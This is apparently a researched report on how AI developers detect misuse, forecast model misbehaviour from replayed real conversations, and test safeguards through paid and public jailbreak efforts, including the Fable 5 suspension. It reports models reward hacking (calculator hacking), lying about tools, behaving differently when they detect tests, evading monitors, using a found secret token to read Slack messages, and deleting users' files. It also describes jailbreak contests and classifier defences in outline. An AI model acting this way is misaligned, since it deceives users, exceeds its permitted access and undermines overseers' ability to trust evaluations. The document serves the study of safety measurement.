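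A fall in detected misuse is hard to interpret because misusers can switch models. Anthropic reports that only one of its 2026 cases, an attempt to copy a model's abilities, involved Claude Fable or its Mythos-class models. Stronger safeguards on those models probably explain part of this. But a Chinese AI company that gave up on Fable moved to an older Claude model and to another American company's model because it thought their safeguards were weaker. A researcher working on dangerous forms of bird flu used Anthropic's weakest models for weeks, since the classifiers on the stronger ones would have blocked the work. The weaker models were less help, which is a real benefit, but the misuse continued.

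### The cases that reach the public

Threat reports contain only misuse that the developer caught, investigated and decided to publish. Anthropic says its cases are the most notable and novel, not typical. When it instead searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions in hostile states, it found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science. The five biology case studies alone would give a much more alarming impression. Anthropic also has an interest in some of the cases it reports. In several, it accuses competing developers of copying Claude, and the biology cases support its argument for giving advanced models only to verified users.

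The same selection affects the statistics. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. They gave each account a risk score based on the attacker, Claude's contribution and the actual or possible damage. The share with a medium score or higher rose from 33% in the first half of that period to 56% in the second. They take this as a sign that AI is making serious attacks easier, but accept that better detection may have contributed.

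A rise from 33% to 56% takes the odds that an account is in the riskier group from about 0.5 to about 1.3. For better detection alone to explain this, the riskier attackers would need to have become about two and a half times as likely to enter the sample, relative to the others. That is a large change for half a year, so some of the increase is probably real.

However, the sample includes only accounts whose activity Anthropic knew enough about to classify. Someone who uses Claude throughout a live attack probably leaves a fuller record than someone who asks for one malicious program, and so may be more likely to be included. Guru and colleagues also point out that attackers increasingly asked for help inside networks they had already entered. This trend fits their explanation, but the evidence for it comes from the same 832 accounts.

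Scanning can also underrate a dangerous attacker if it measures the wrong thing. The most dangerous attacker in the study had run an espionage campaign. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports that Anthropic first noticed it as suspicious activity in mid-September 2025. The attacker received the maximum risk score of 100 but had used only 30 of the standard hacking techniques that the researchers counted, about as many as each of dozens of medium-risk accounts. The campaign stood out because Claude carried out many stages of the attack in sequence and decided for itself what to do next. The standard catalogue of techniques had no entry for that, so a system that only counted techniques would have ranked the campaign as unremarkable. Anthropic has since begun developing ways to detect this kind of autonomous activity.

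## Forecasting GPT-5 misbehaviour from real conversations

A developer can also use the conversations it scans for misuse to test its next model. In March 2026, OpenAI had GPT-5.4 write the next reply in conversations that people had held with the previous model, and counted how often the replies broke the company's rules or deceived the user. After release, it made the same count on GPT-5.4's real replies. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, published in June 2026, compares the two counts and is the most direct test so far of whether a developer can predict how a model will behave in use.

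### How the replay works

OpenAI calls the method deployment simulation. It has five steps:

1. Researchers pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. They keep each conversation up to that message and discard the rest.
2. The unreleased model writes the next reply.
3. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
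4. A grader labels each reply, following a fixed instruction for each kind of misbehaviour. The share of bad replies becomes the forecast, which the researchers freeze.
5. After release, the same grader labels the new model's real replies, and the researchers compare the two rates.

The replay uses an ordinary mix of messages, so its failure rate can serve directly as a prediction of how often the model will fail in real use. A high failure rate on most other safety tests is a poor guide to this, because people wrote or chose the prompts to be likely to cause trouble.

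The study covered the "Thinking" versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, which reason at length before they answer. It used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, more than half of them with GPT-5.4. For GPT-5.4, the researchers tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven were disallowed content, such as hate or help with self-harm. Most of the others were forms of deception, such as the model claiming to have finished work it had not done. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective.

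The researchers compared the replay with two simpler methods. One used OpenAI's "challenging prompts", which are real messages that had made earlier models misbehave. OpenAI already relied on these prompts for launch decisions. The other method assumed that the new model would misbehave as often as the last one.

### Large changes and small ones

The replay was good at predicting the direction of large changes. For the kinds of disallowed content that the challenging prompts also covered, rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one release to the next in 13 cases. The replay got the direction right in 12 of them and the challenging prompts in 7.

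All five cases in which only the replay was right concerned extremism or violent wrongdoing. No model had failed on the challenging prompts for extremism, so those prompts could not predict a rise or a fall. Without the three extremism cases, the replay was right in 9 of 10 cases and the challenging prompts in 7. The replay still looks better, but nine of the original 13 cases were retrospective and all came from one company, so the size of its advantage is uncertain. When small changes count as well, the replay was right in 20 of 27 cases and the challenging prompts in 16.

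OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) also compares predicted rates with actual ones. Across 60 forecasts for three releases, the correlation between them was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. The median error was a factor of 1.5, so a typical forecast for a true rate of 10 in 100,000 would be about 7 or 15.

These figures are less impressive than they sound, because some kinds of misbehaviour are always much more common than others. Any method that predicts many invented facts and little extremism will get a high correlation. On the published figures for GPT-5.4 alone, the correlation is about 0.88 for the replay and 0.87 for simply reusing GPT-5.2's rates, and the median error is about 1.5 for both.

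### Where the forecasts failed

Before looking at GPT-5.4's real behaviour, the researchers registered the hypothesis that the replay would forecast it better overall than the previous model's rates. They scored each forecast by how unlikely it made the number of bad replies they later counted. The replay did better on 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour but slightly worse on average (*p* = 0.66). If the two methods were equally good, chance would produce a result at least this favourable to the replay about two-thirds of the time.

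The table shows some of the best and worst forecasts, in bad replies per 100,000.

| Kind of misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Stating facts that its own reasoning treats as untrue | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
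| Calculator hacking (described below) | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The replay showed in advance that GPT-5.4 would lie about its tools three times as often as GPT-5.2, which the old rate alone could not have shown. But the forecast for calculator hacking was 21 times too low. The forecast for emotional reliance was a third of the actual rate, and would have led a developer to expect a slight decrease when the rate more than doubled.

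The replay was more useful when rates moved a lot. It predicted new rates more accurately than the old rates did for 8 of the 11 kinds of misbehaviour that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but for only 3 of the 9 that changed less. A fixed bias in OpenAI's replay system partly explains this. When a rate has hardly changed, the old rate is already close, and the bias makes the replay less accurate. Comparing two models in the same replay removes some of the bias, which helps explain why the replay was better at predicting whether rates would rise or fall than at predicting the rates themselves.

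The researchers traced their largest errors by having GPT-5.4 replay its own real conversations. Because the model and the messages were the same as in real use, any difference in behaviour had to come from the replay system. This difference was the main source of the largest errors, and without it the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect that they ran the model through different software from the software that serves ChatGPT, and say they have since fixed this. Such errors may therefore be easier to fix than errors caused by changes in what users ask, though the factor of 2.5 comes from correcting the forecast afterwards.

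The history of the forecasts is another reason for caution. OpenAI's researchers registered a first set in early March, before release. They then improved the replay system and registered a second set on 20 April, when GPT-5.4 was already in use but before they had looked at the results. After looking, they corrected two errors in the figures for the simpler methods, both of which had favoured the replay. The replay's advantage over the challenging prompts had a *p*-value of 0.13 with the first forecasts, 0.006 with the second and 0.047 after the corrections. The researchers reported all of this and do not treat the last figure as confirmation. The first set, the only one made entirely before release, did not clearly beat either of the simpler methods.

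OpenAI had published some of those early forecasts at launch. The *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) estimated that 99.9534% of replies would comply with the harassment policy, or about 47 violations per 100,000 replies. OpenAI expected the real rate to be lower because other safeguards would block some bad replies. The measured rate was 63 per 100,000, although the measuring system had changed since the forecast. An error of this size matters little for OpenAI's main use of the forecasts, which was to check that nothing had become dramatically worse.

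Real rates of misbehaviour also drift after release. For the typical kind, the rate varied more from week to week under a single model than between successive models. Updates to the system prompt may explain some of this variation. A forecast can therefore be right one week and wrong another. The researchers now think they should have replayed only the most recent conversations.

### Calculator hacking

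The worst forecast involved a fault that first appeared in GPT-5.1 and was that model's most frequent misaligned behaviour. The model did arithmetic with its browser tool, which is meant for searching the web, and behaved as though it had run a search. OpenAI classes this as reward hacking, in which a model learns a behaviour that scores well in training without doing what the score was meant to encourage.

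A user would hardly notice this behaviour. Suppose someone asks what a 3% rise would add to a salary of £31,400. The model types the sum into the browser tool and correctly answers £942. The user may trust the answer slightly more because the model seemed to look something up, but has no reason to complain. Even hundreds of millions of uses might therefore produce no useful reports. The behaviour still matters because it gives a false impression of how the model reached its answer. If the model did the same with a medical question, the user could believe it had checked sources when it had not.

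The researchers later had GPT-5.1 replay conversations from the previous model and ran their audit on the results. The audit found calculator hacking without an instruction to look for it, so OpenAI could have found the fault before release. The old conversations only needed to contain the ordinary requests that triggered the fault, not the fault itself.

This is encouraging, but it is one success with a fairly common fault, and the researchers already knew the answer. An audit that catches only one in twenty new faults would have a 5% chance of catching any given one, so a single success doesn't rule out an audit that bad at the usual 95% level. Calculator hacking was the only significant new fault the researchers knew of in ChatGPT during the period. The study would not include any others that both the audit and OpenAI's other checks missed.

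An audit of about 700,000 real conversations with GPT-5.4 found no new kind of misbehaviour. The researchers conclude that any new kind probably occurred in less than about 0.003% of replies. At that rate, the sample should contain about 20 examples, and the chance of fewer than ten would be about 0.5%. The rule of three would give a much lower limit, about 0.0004%, but it applies only if one example is enough for discovery. The researchers instead assumed that the audit would need ten examples and would always discover the behaviour once it had them. It is doubtful that ten would always be enough, since an auditing model that does not classify a behaviour as wrong could miss ten examples as easily as one.

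### Tests that look like tests

The replay also avoids a problem with many conventional safety tests, which is that models can often tell they are being tested. The researchers collected transcripts of GPT-5.2 from real use, from replays and from conventional tests, including coding tasks, a mathematics competition and tests for scheming. They then asked a separate copy of GPT-5.2 whether each transcript came from a test. They also searched GPT-5.2's reasoning for remarks about being tested and for "metagaming", or reasoning about how somebody will grade or monitor the model.

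| | Real use | Replay | Conventional tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classified as a test when asked | 5.4% | 5.1% | 98.9–100% |
| Reasoning includes metagaming | 0.12% | 0.08% | 0.8–76% |
| Reasoning mentions a test of the model's alignment | 0.018% | 0.007% | 0–27% |

The judge mostly relied on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or an instruction to save the answer in a file called solution.py. In most of the 5% of real conversations that it misclassified, people were trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

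Good results on a recognisable test are weak evidence of good behaviour in real use if the model behaves better when it detects a test. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of situations it classifies as real and 1% of those it classifies as tests (both figures are invented). If it recognises 90% of test cases, the test will show a failure rate of 1.9%, about a fifth of the real one. If the next version has the same tendencies but recognises every test case, the measured rate will fall to 1%, and the developer may report progress even though the model behaves no better in real use.

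There is some evidence that models behave differently when they are aware of being tested. In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (2025), Marius Hobbhahn of the testing organisation Apollo Research reports that removing a model's awareness of being tested increased covert misbehaviour, and that adding such awareness reduced it. Apollo later tested GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. The model's reasoning mentioned that it was being evaluated in 41% of samples at one reasoning setting and 51% at a higher one. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Apollo concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence for or against its alignment, given this awareness and the short testing period.

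A bad result can also mislead, because a model that treats its environment as a toy one may be careless in ways it would avoid if real files were at stake.

Two qualifications apply to the GPT-5.2 figures. A model that can identify a test when asked does not necessarily think about it while working. The judge recognised nearly all of the mathematics competition transcripts, but only 1.5% of them contained metagaming. Evaluation awareness is a serious problem for tests of honesty and obedience, where a model might have a reason to behave differently, but a model has little reason to give wrong answers in a mathematics test. The comparison also left out the challenging prompts. Those come from real conversations, and OpenAI says that such tests don't have this problem, so it probably doesn't explain why the replay outperformed them.

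### Replaying the work of coding agents

A chat reply is easy to regenerate, but an agent's work on a software project is harder to regenerate. The agent may make hundreds of tool calls that read files, change them or contact other systems, and each result affects what it does next. If an unreleased model made those calls on live systems, it could cause the damage the test is meant to predict.

OpenAI uses another language model to simulate the tools' responses. To keep them realistic, the researchers gave this simulator the original transcript, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to some network services. They tested it on about 120,000 coding tasks from OpenAI's own staff, with GPT-5.5 continuing work that GPT-5.4 had done. A judge then saw one real and one simulated continuation and had to pick the real one. The judge chose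 wrongly 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of the extra resources, and 49.5% of the time when it had all of them, which is about the rate expected from guessing. The researchers had tuned both the simulator and the judge over eight rounds, so this may be close to the best the system could do.

OpenAI has since used replays for later models. It reported that GPT-5.6 was more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what users wanted, for example by taking actions they had not asked for, though rates remained low. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that many of these observations came from replays. The users whose files GPT-5.6 deleted in July 2026 were therefore reporting a severe example of a tendency that OpenAI had already measured. Their reports added evidence of how much harm this tendency could do on a real computer without the usual protections.

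OpenAI replayed 54,218 internal coding tasks with Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. A monitor flagged serious misbehaviour, meaning actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, in 34 of Astra's replays and 73 of Sol's. By a rough calculation, the difference is nearly four standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. In one flagged case, a user had asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications, and Astra found a running service's secret token and used it to read Slack messages as that service. Although Astra had fewer flags overall, it was flagged more often than Sol for searching for credentials.

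But Astra's reasoning also showed awareness of being evaluated more often, in 9.6% of the replays, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic. Because the original traffic came from a mix of models, the gap between it and Astra's replays may partly reflect Astra's own tendency to treat conversations as tests. The realism judge was fooled 42.6% of the time, which suggests that the simulation was good but no longer nearly perfect. When OpenAI excluded tasks in which either model had mentioned an evaluation, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags. This is reassuring if a model's suspicion of being tested shows up in what it writes.

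Real use also contains misleading clues that a model is being evaluated. According to one reply in a forum discussion of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, models tend to mention evaluations when a tool returns an error or when a file has changed since they last looked at it. Even a perfectly realistic replay would therefore contain some evaluation awareness.

### What outsiders can do without private logs

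The replay depends on private conversations, which only the developer has, so the researchers repeated it with WildChat, a public collection of 1 million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. Its users used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for free and agreed to have their chats published.

The researchers took about 100,000 of these conversations and had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each write a new final reply. Their forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 when they used recent private conversations. When they used WildChat to predict which of two models would show more of a given misbehaviour, they were right 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The result is modest, but better than might be expected from chats that were two or three years old.

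Sheahan and Carroll (2026) extended the test to two older OpenAI models in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* Nineteen out of twenty forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. That is accurate enough to distinguish a common fault from a rare one, but not to tell whether a fault's rate has doubled. WildChat conversations also reproduced calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at a rate similar to the real one, so an outside researcher with access to the model and its tool calls could in principle have found it.

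WildChat was much less useful for predicting agentic faults, such as lying about tools or promising to work in the background. Sheahan and Carroll report that errors on six such categories were about 37 times those on the rest. That is hard to reconcile with their average error of 3.6 for all eight misalignment categories, which include the same six. A few very large errors may account for most of the 37-fold difference, so it is safer to conclude only that WildChat is a poor guide to these faults. The brevity of the conversations is a fairly clear reason. Two thirds of those sampled had no more than two user messages, and 3% consisted of a single greeting.

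Outsiders also usually can't see a model's private reasoning. Hiding it from the grader raised the average error on misalignment from 3.6 to 4.0, so graders can find many faults from the replies and tool calls alone. But the error roughly tripled for concealed uncertainty, which is hard to detect from a confident answer without seeing the model's reasoning.

Public conversations also allow comparisons between companies. Sheahan and Carroll had 15 models from four developers answer 10,000 WildChat prompts and asked GPT-5.4 to flag anything it considered misaligned. For the 11 models that also had scores from Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing models in invented high-stakes scenarios, the two rankings were almost identical (a rank correlation of 0.97). One possible explanation is that a model's behaviour in everyday chats predicts its behaviour when the stakes are high. Sheahan and Carroll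 also consider the possibility that Petri's overall score mostly reflects everyday faults such as invented facts and excessive compliance. As an OpenAI model, GPT-5.4 may have favoured its own family, although replacing it with an older OpenAI model hardly changed the order.

### Traffic and faults that the replay misses

The ChatGPT forecasts cover only part of OpenAI's traffic. They exclude business accounts, software that uses OpenAI's API, the Codex coding assistant, and conversations with attached files. They also exclude Temporary Chats and users who had opted out of having their data used to improve OpenAI's models. These exclusions protect privacy, but they may remove some of the most sensitive conversations, since people with something delicate to discuss have more reason to opt out.

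Agreement between forecast and outcome doesn't show that the graders are right, because the same graders produced both numbers. If a grader misses half of all flattering replies both before and after release, the forecast can still match the measured outcome.

The graders for deception also read the model's reasoning and, by definition, can count a fact as fabricated only if that reasoning shows the model didn't believe it. This works as long as the reasoning is legible. OpenAI found that Astra was less likely than earlier models to include incriminating information in its reasoning, and that it could sometimes evade monitors when told to. If a later model stopped writing down its doubts, the measured rate of fabrication would fall even if the model misled users as often as before.

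Rare failures are also hard to forecast. OpenAI says its replays can't be expected to measure anything that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of 1 million.

One remedy is to sample risky conversations more heavily and then correct the estimate for the oversampling. Suppose, for illustration, that a classifier that needs little compute can pick out the riskiest 1% of conversations, and that 90% of the failures occur among them. A failure with an overall rate of 1 in 10 million then has a rate of 9 in 1 million within that group, so replaying 1 million conversations from the group should produce about nine failures. Multiplying the measured rate by 1% gives an overall rate of 0.9 in 10 million, close to the true rate. This estimate misses failures outside the group, so some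 of the sample should still come from the other 99% of conversations. The approach fails if the classifier selects the wrong conversations, and a developer is least likely to know which ones to select when the fault is new.

OpenAI's *Research and Releases* describes LASER, a method for finding such conversations that combines simple classifiers with reasoning models to identify the most valuable data for safety tests. The full name, Logistic Augmented Sampling over Embeddings, Recursively, suggests a loop in which a reasoning model labels some conversations, a classifier learns from the labels where similar ones are likely to be, and the search continues there. Such a method should find more failures for the same effort, but estimating the failure rate from them would require correcting for how the conversations were selected.

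Jones and colleagues studied rare model behaviours by estimating the probability that each prompt would produce a dangerous answer, rather than recording whether it did. Most prompts have a negligible probability, and a few have a much higher one. The highest probability in a sample grows predictably with the sample's size, so a developer can extrapolate from a small test to a larger number of prompts. The researchers' forecasts worked for up to about 1,000 times as many prompts as they had tested. The extrapolation assumes that later prompts are of the same kind, so the forecast could fail if people use the model in a new way.

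### How much could better testing have found?

These results support the argument that developers miss many failures before release because they do not test on realistic inputs. Ordinary requests and a model that checked the replies were enough to find calculator hacking, without a clever attacker or a billion users. Realistic inputs help only if developers also measure the right behaviour and act on the results. Replaying real conversations with a grader for sycophancy would very likely have revealed the flattery in the April 2025 update of GPT-4o too, but OpenAI might have overruled the result, as it overruled its testers.

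Some faults become visible only in what the user does next. Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, had models search real ChatGPT conversations for signs that a user's mood was getting worse. Conversations with such signs were about twice as likely as others to contain a violation of OpenAI's rules for its models. In one, a user asked ambiguously for an Excel macro to delete some data. ChatGPT wrote code that removed entire rows, which became clear only when the user ran it and lost everything. A replay stops after one reply, so the grader would have seen plausible code but not the data loss.

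In early trials, the researchers found no meaningful improvement from simulating several turns. That result may hold for average rates but not for harms that build slowly. The earlier part of each replayed conversation was written with the old model, so a replay can't show how someone would change over weeks of talking to the new one.

The more basic objection is that the method tests a new model before release but relies on conversations with its released predecessor. A company launching its first chatbot has no such conversations. It could use WildChat, which also came from released models, and accept larger errors. After failures in an internal trial of a long-running model, OpenAI concluded that tests should match the mix and length of real tasks, and it built new tests from the incidents it had seen.

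The objection matters less for a routine update. Most people asked GPT-5.4 for roughly what they had asked GPT-5.2, and changes in their requests caused smaller errors than faults in the replay system did. The objection matters more when a model can do something new, because conversations from before ChatGPT could operate a computer don't show what people would ask it to do with one, or which instructions they would forget to give.

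## Jailbreaks found by paid testers and by the public

Ordinary users rarely try hard to get past a model's safeguards, so replaying their conversations is a poor test of how the safeguards would withstand a determined attack. Developers learn more from people who attack a model deliberately. Some are paid to do this before release, and others do it on their own initiative afterwards.

A jailbreak that the developer can reproduce is proof of a weakness. The number of jailbreaks found is harder to interpret because it depends on how hard people looked. Suppose testers spend 10,000 hours on one model and find ten jailbreaks, then spend 500 hours on another and find five. The first model has twice as many known jailbreaks, but testers found them ten times as fast in the second. Neither the count nor the rate measures how often criminals use the jailbreaks, which the developer can learn only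 by searching its traffic.

### One kind of defence, two tests

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes a defence that Anthropic built around Claude. One classifier checks what the user sends, and another checks Claude's answer as Claude writes it and stops the answer if it looks harmful. Anthropic trained both on artificial examples generated from written lists of allowed and forbidden subjects. The main aim was to prevent universal jailbreaks, which are tricks that work on most harmful questions. Making a weapon involves many steps, and a novice would need detailed answers to nearly all of their questions, so a trick that works on only one or two would not get them far.

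Anthropic first invited selected testers to attack a prototype for money. In February 2025, it opened a similar system to the public, according to *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the company's shorter account of the work.

| | Paid test | Public challenge |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 183 active, out of 405 invited | 339 |
| Duration | Two months | One week |
| Estimated effort | 4,720 hours | 3,700 hours |
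| Forbidden questions | 10, on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 8, on chemical weapons |
| Reward | Up to $15,000 per report, depending on how many questions it answered | $10,000 for the first to pass all eight, $20,000 for the first to do so with a universal jailbreak |
| Total paid | $95,000 | $55,000 |
| Passed every question | Nobody | Four, one of them with a universal jailbreak |

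An answer passed a question in the paid test if it scored at least half as much as one from a model without safeguards. Graders based the score on how much of the key information the answer contained. Of 113 reports, nine passed more than six questions and none passed all ten. When Sharma and colleagues required about as much detail as the unprotected model gave, no report passed more than five. Many of the best reports had exploited the automatic grading, and the researchers believe those answers were much less useful than their scores implied.

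One report did seem to pass everything, because a software error let Claude go on writing briefly after the classifier had flagged its answer. Sharma and colleagues reasonably didn't count this against the classifiers, but an attacker could still have exploited it. A test of the classifiers alone would have missed the error.

Nobody passed all eight questions in the first five days of the public challenge, but four participants did in the last two days. Luck could explain part of the difference between the tests. If people found a universal jailbreak once every 3,700 hours on average, there would be about a 28% chance of finding none in the 4,720 hours of the paid test. But if participants passed every question at an average rate of four per 3,700 hours, the chance that nobody would do so in 4,720 hours is under 1%.

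Several features of the challenge made success easier. Participants could check their answers immediately with an automatic grader, whereas the paid testers mostly got one retry per report. Real attackers would have no such grader and would have to follow the instructions to find out whether they worked. The challenge's prizes, announced on the third day, were for passing every question. The paid test also rewarded partial success, which gave testers less reason to keep going. More people took part in the challenge, and Anthropic had not selected them.

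The change in the system probably mattered more. The prototype was so cautious that it would have refused about 44% of ordinary Claude.ai traffic. Anthropic then developed classifiers for chemical weapons that raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points, and it presumably used these in the challenge.

Later tests support this explanation. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) gave paid testers a defence with the same two-classifier design, set to refuse about 0.1% of WildChat conversations. This time the paid testers found four universal jailbreaks. Paid testers could therefore break the defence without a public challenge once its setting was loose enough for real use.

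### Fewer finds in later systems

Cunningham and colleagues then tested three newer designs. The table gives the results from paid testers. A jailbreak counted as high-risk if it got the model to answer more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail of an unprotected model, and as universal if it did so for all eight.

| Defence | Attempts | High-risk finds | Universal finds |
|---|---|---|---|
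| Separate classifiers for questions and answers | 695,000 | 13 | 4 |
| One classifier that reads both together | 226,000 | 2 | 1 |
| Cheaper two-stage version | 569,000 | 5 | 0 |
| Final version for everyday use | 198,000 | 1 | 0 |

The final version had the lowest rate of high-risk finds per attempt, but testers also made the fewest attempts on it. If it were as weak as the first defence in the table, 198,000 attempts would produce about 3.7 high-risk finds on average, with a 12% chance of one or none. The absence of universal finds is even weaker evidence, because the first defence's rate would produce only 1.1 on average, and none about a third of the time. The new design may well be better, and other tests in the paper suggest that it is, but these counts don't establish it.

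A bounty can miss universal jailbreaks that exist. Paid testers made 569,000 attempts on the two-stage version and found none, but experts working outside the bounty found some, using automated tools and a lot of effort. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* states that the institute found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested.

Since some jailbreak probably exists for any current model, the time needed to find one is a more useful measure than whether anyone has found one. AISI needed 40 times as much expert time to find a jailbreak for biological misuse in one model as in another released six months earlier. That is a large gain in safety if attackers have to find their own jailbreaks, but it helps much less if they can copy someone else's. Published times can also understate how hard jailbreaks are to find. The four universal jailbreaks found against the first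 defence took an average of 27 hours each, but that average leaves out everyone who tried for hours and found nothing.

The number of jailbreaks found also depends on what counts as a separate jailbreak. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, mention research in which one of them found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models by combining simple, publicly known methods. Many of those combinations may exploit the same few weaknesses, so fixing one weakness could remove dozens of jailbreaks from the count.

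Rewards have risen too. Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, reports that Gray Swan's October 2026 contest offered $300,000 in prizes for ways to jailbreak leading developers' models. Pogorelec (2026), in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*, reports that OpenAI raised its top payment to that amount the following month, though its bug bounty covers security flaws in general. Bigger prizes should attract more skilled people, so the number of jailbreaks found could rise even while models become harder to break.

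### The report that took two Claude models offline

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. The company, government testers and private organisations had already spent thousands of hours attacking its safeguards, and Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says none had found a universal jailbreak. Three days after the release, the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, for selected security organisations. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone.

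A weakness found by outsiders led to the order. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government issued the order after learning of a report by Amazon researchers, who had got past Fable 5's safeguards and had it identify several software vulnerabilities. Fortune (2026) also attributes the order to this research, and quotes a cybersecurity chief executive who had seen the findings and said the work was not aimed at attacks. The government has put more of the blame on Anthropic's conduct. A senior official quoted in FOX Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* said the company had responded recklessly to the problems.

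Anthropic tested other models on the same tasks, and several weaker ones, including GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a vulnerability, and every model Anthropic tested could do that too. If these results are right, the jailbreak gave an attacker almost nothing new. Anthropic had an interest in reaching this conclusion. Its description of the work as "routine defensive cybersecurity" also fits the exploit code less well than the rest, since the company lists exploit development among the high-risk uses that Fable 5 should block.

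The Amazon report was consistent with the pre-launch tests. Testers had looked mainly for a universal jailbreak, and Anthropic had said at launch that narrower ones were likely to exist. In this case, post-release evidence added little to what was known about the model's dangers, but because of it, hundreds of millions of people lost access to the model for nearly three weeks.

Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but that figure doesn't measure how well the classifier blocks other techniques. The classifier also flags more harmless requests during ordinary programming. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

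### Deciding whether an answer is dangerous

Much of the dispute over Fable 5 was about whether its answers were dangerous. A successful jailbreak does not settle this by itself, because the jailbroken model may give information that is wrong or that anyone could find in a textbook.

For weapons questions, Anthropic compared each answer with one from a model without safeguards, so nobody had to try out the instructions. But this measures how closely the two answers match, so a jailbroken answer could score well by repeating the other model's mistakes. In the public challenge, the grader sometimes refused to grade answers about chemical weapons. Anthropic later found that better grading would have changed the outcome for 0.26% of submissions.

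After restoring Fable 5, Anthropic published a draft scale for cyber jailbreaks, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It scores a jailbreak on four things:

- how far it takes an attacker beyond tools they already have
- how many kinds of attack it works for
- how little effort it takes to turn into a real attack
- how easily an attacker could obtain it

The scores add up to a level from 0 to 4, and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. A jailbreak that scores zero on the first criterion gets level 0 whatever its other scores. Staff can raise the calculated level if they think it is too low for the risk, but they can't lower it.

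A jailbreak's severity level can change while the model stays the same. Anthropic gives the example of a jailbreak that gets a model to find Log4Shell, a software flaw that became public in December 2021. The jailbreak would have been serious before then, but today it would be at level 0 because every scanner detects Log4Shell. Severity can also rise, because a jailbreak that one trusted researcher keeps secret becomes easier to obtain once somebody posts it online.

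That jailbreak would presumably score at or near zero, going by Anthropic's account of the Amazon report. The scale is still sensible, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave, who are generally critical of developers, support it. Its first criterion would be more convincing if someone other than the developer made the comparison with other models.

### Who learns about a jailbreak

People who find jailbreaks have different reasons for publishing them or keeping them secret. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, OpenAI and Anthropic pay independent researchers for jailbreaks that produce information about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, but the researchers must be accepted into the company's programme and sign a confidentiality agreement. Anthropic's terms forbid them from disclosing even fixed jailbreaks without its consent. Many people post their finds on X instead. Criminals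 and terrorists have strong reasons not to tell either the developer or the public.

As a result, the public record contains many jailbreaks from people who wanted attention or objected to the terms of paid testing, and few from paid testers. A developer that forbids its testers to publish could look safer than one that allows it. Outsiders also can't see how long a developer took to fix what its testers found.

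After the government's order, Anthropic set up a more open channel for reporting cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5. It doesn't pay for reports, but anyone can submit a jailbreak without signing a confidentiality agreement, tell other affected developers about it, and publish it after agreeing on the timing with Anthropic. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that outside pressure explains why Anthropic handles cyber jailbreaks more openly than weapons jailbreaks.

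Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude jailbreaks from any programmes they have for reporting security flaws. Google points users to the feedback tools in its products instead. When Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried the thumbs-down button, they could label an answer as unsafe but could not describe the method that had produced it, and they received no acknowledgement. SpaceXAI directs jailbreak reports to an email address. Barton-Cooper used it in October 2025 to report a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. The only response was an automated reply.

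### The case for a shared reporting system

In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including the main developers. Many of the researchers they spoke to did not know that OpenAI and Anthropic had reporting channels. The reporting forms had between 7 and 53 fields. Only three systems allowed anonymous reports, and most collected the model's name but not its version or whether the person had used a website, an app or another company's product. Engineers need those details, as the slow search for the causes of Claude's faults in 2025 and 2026 showed.

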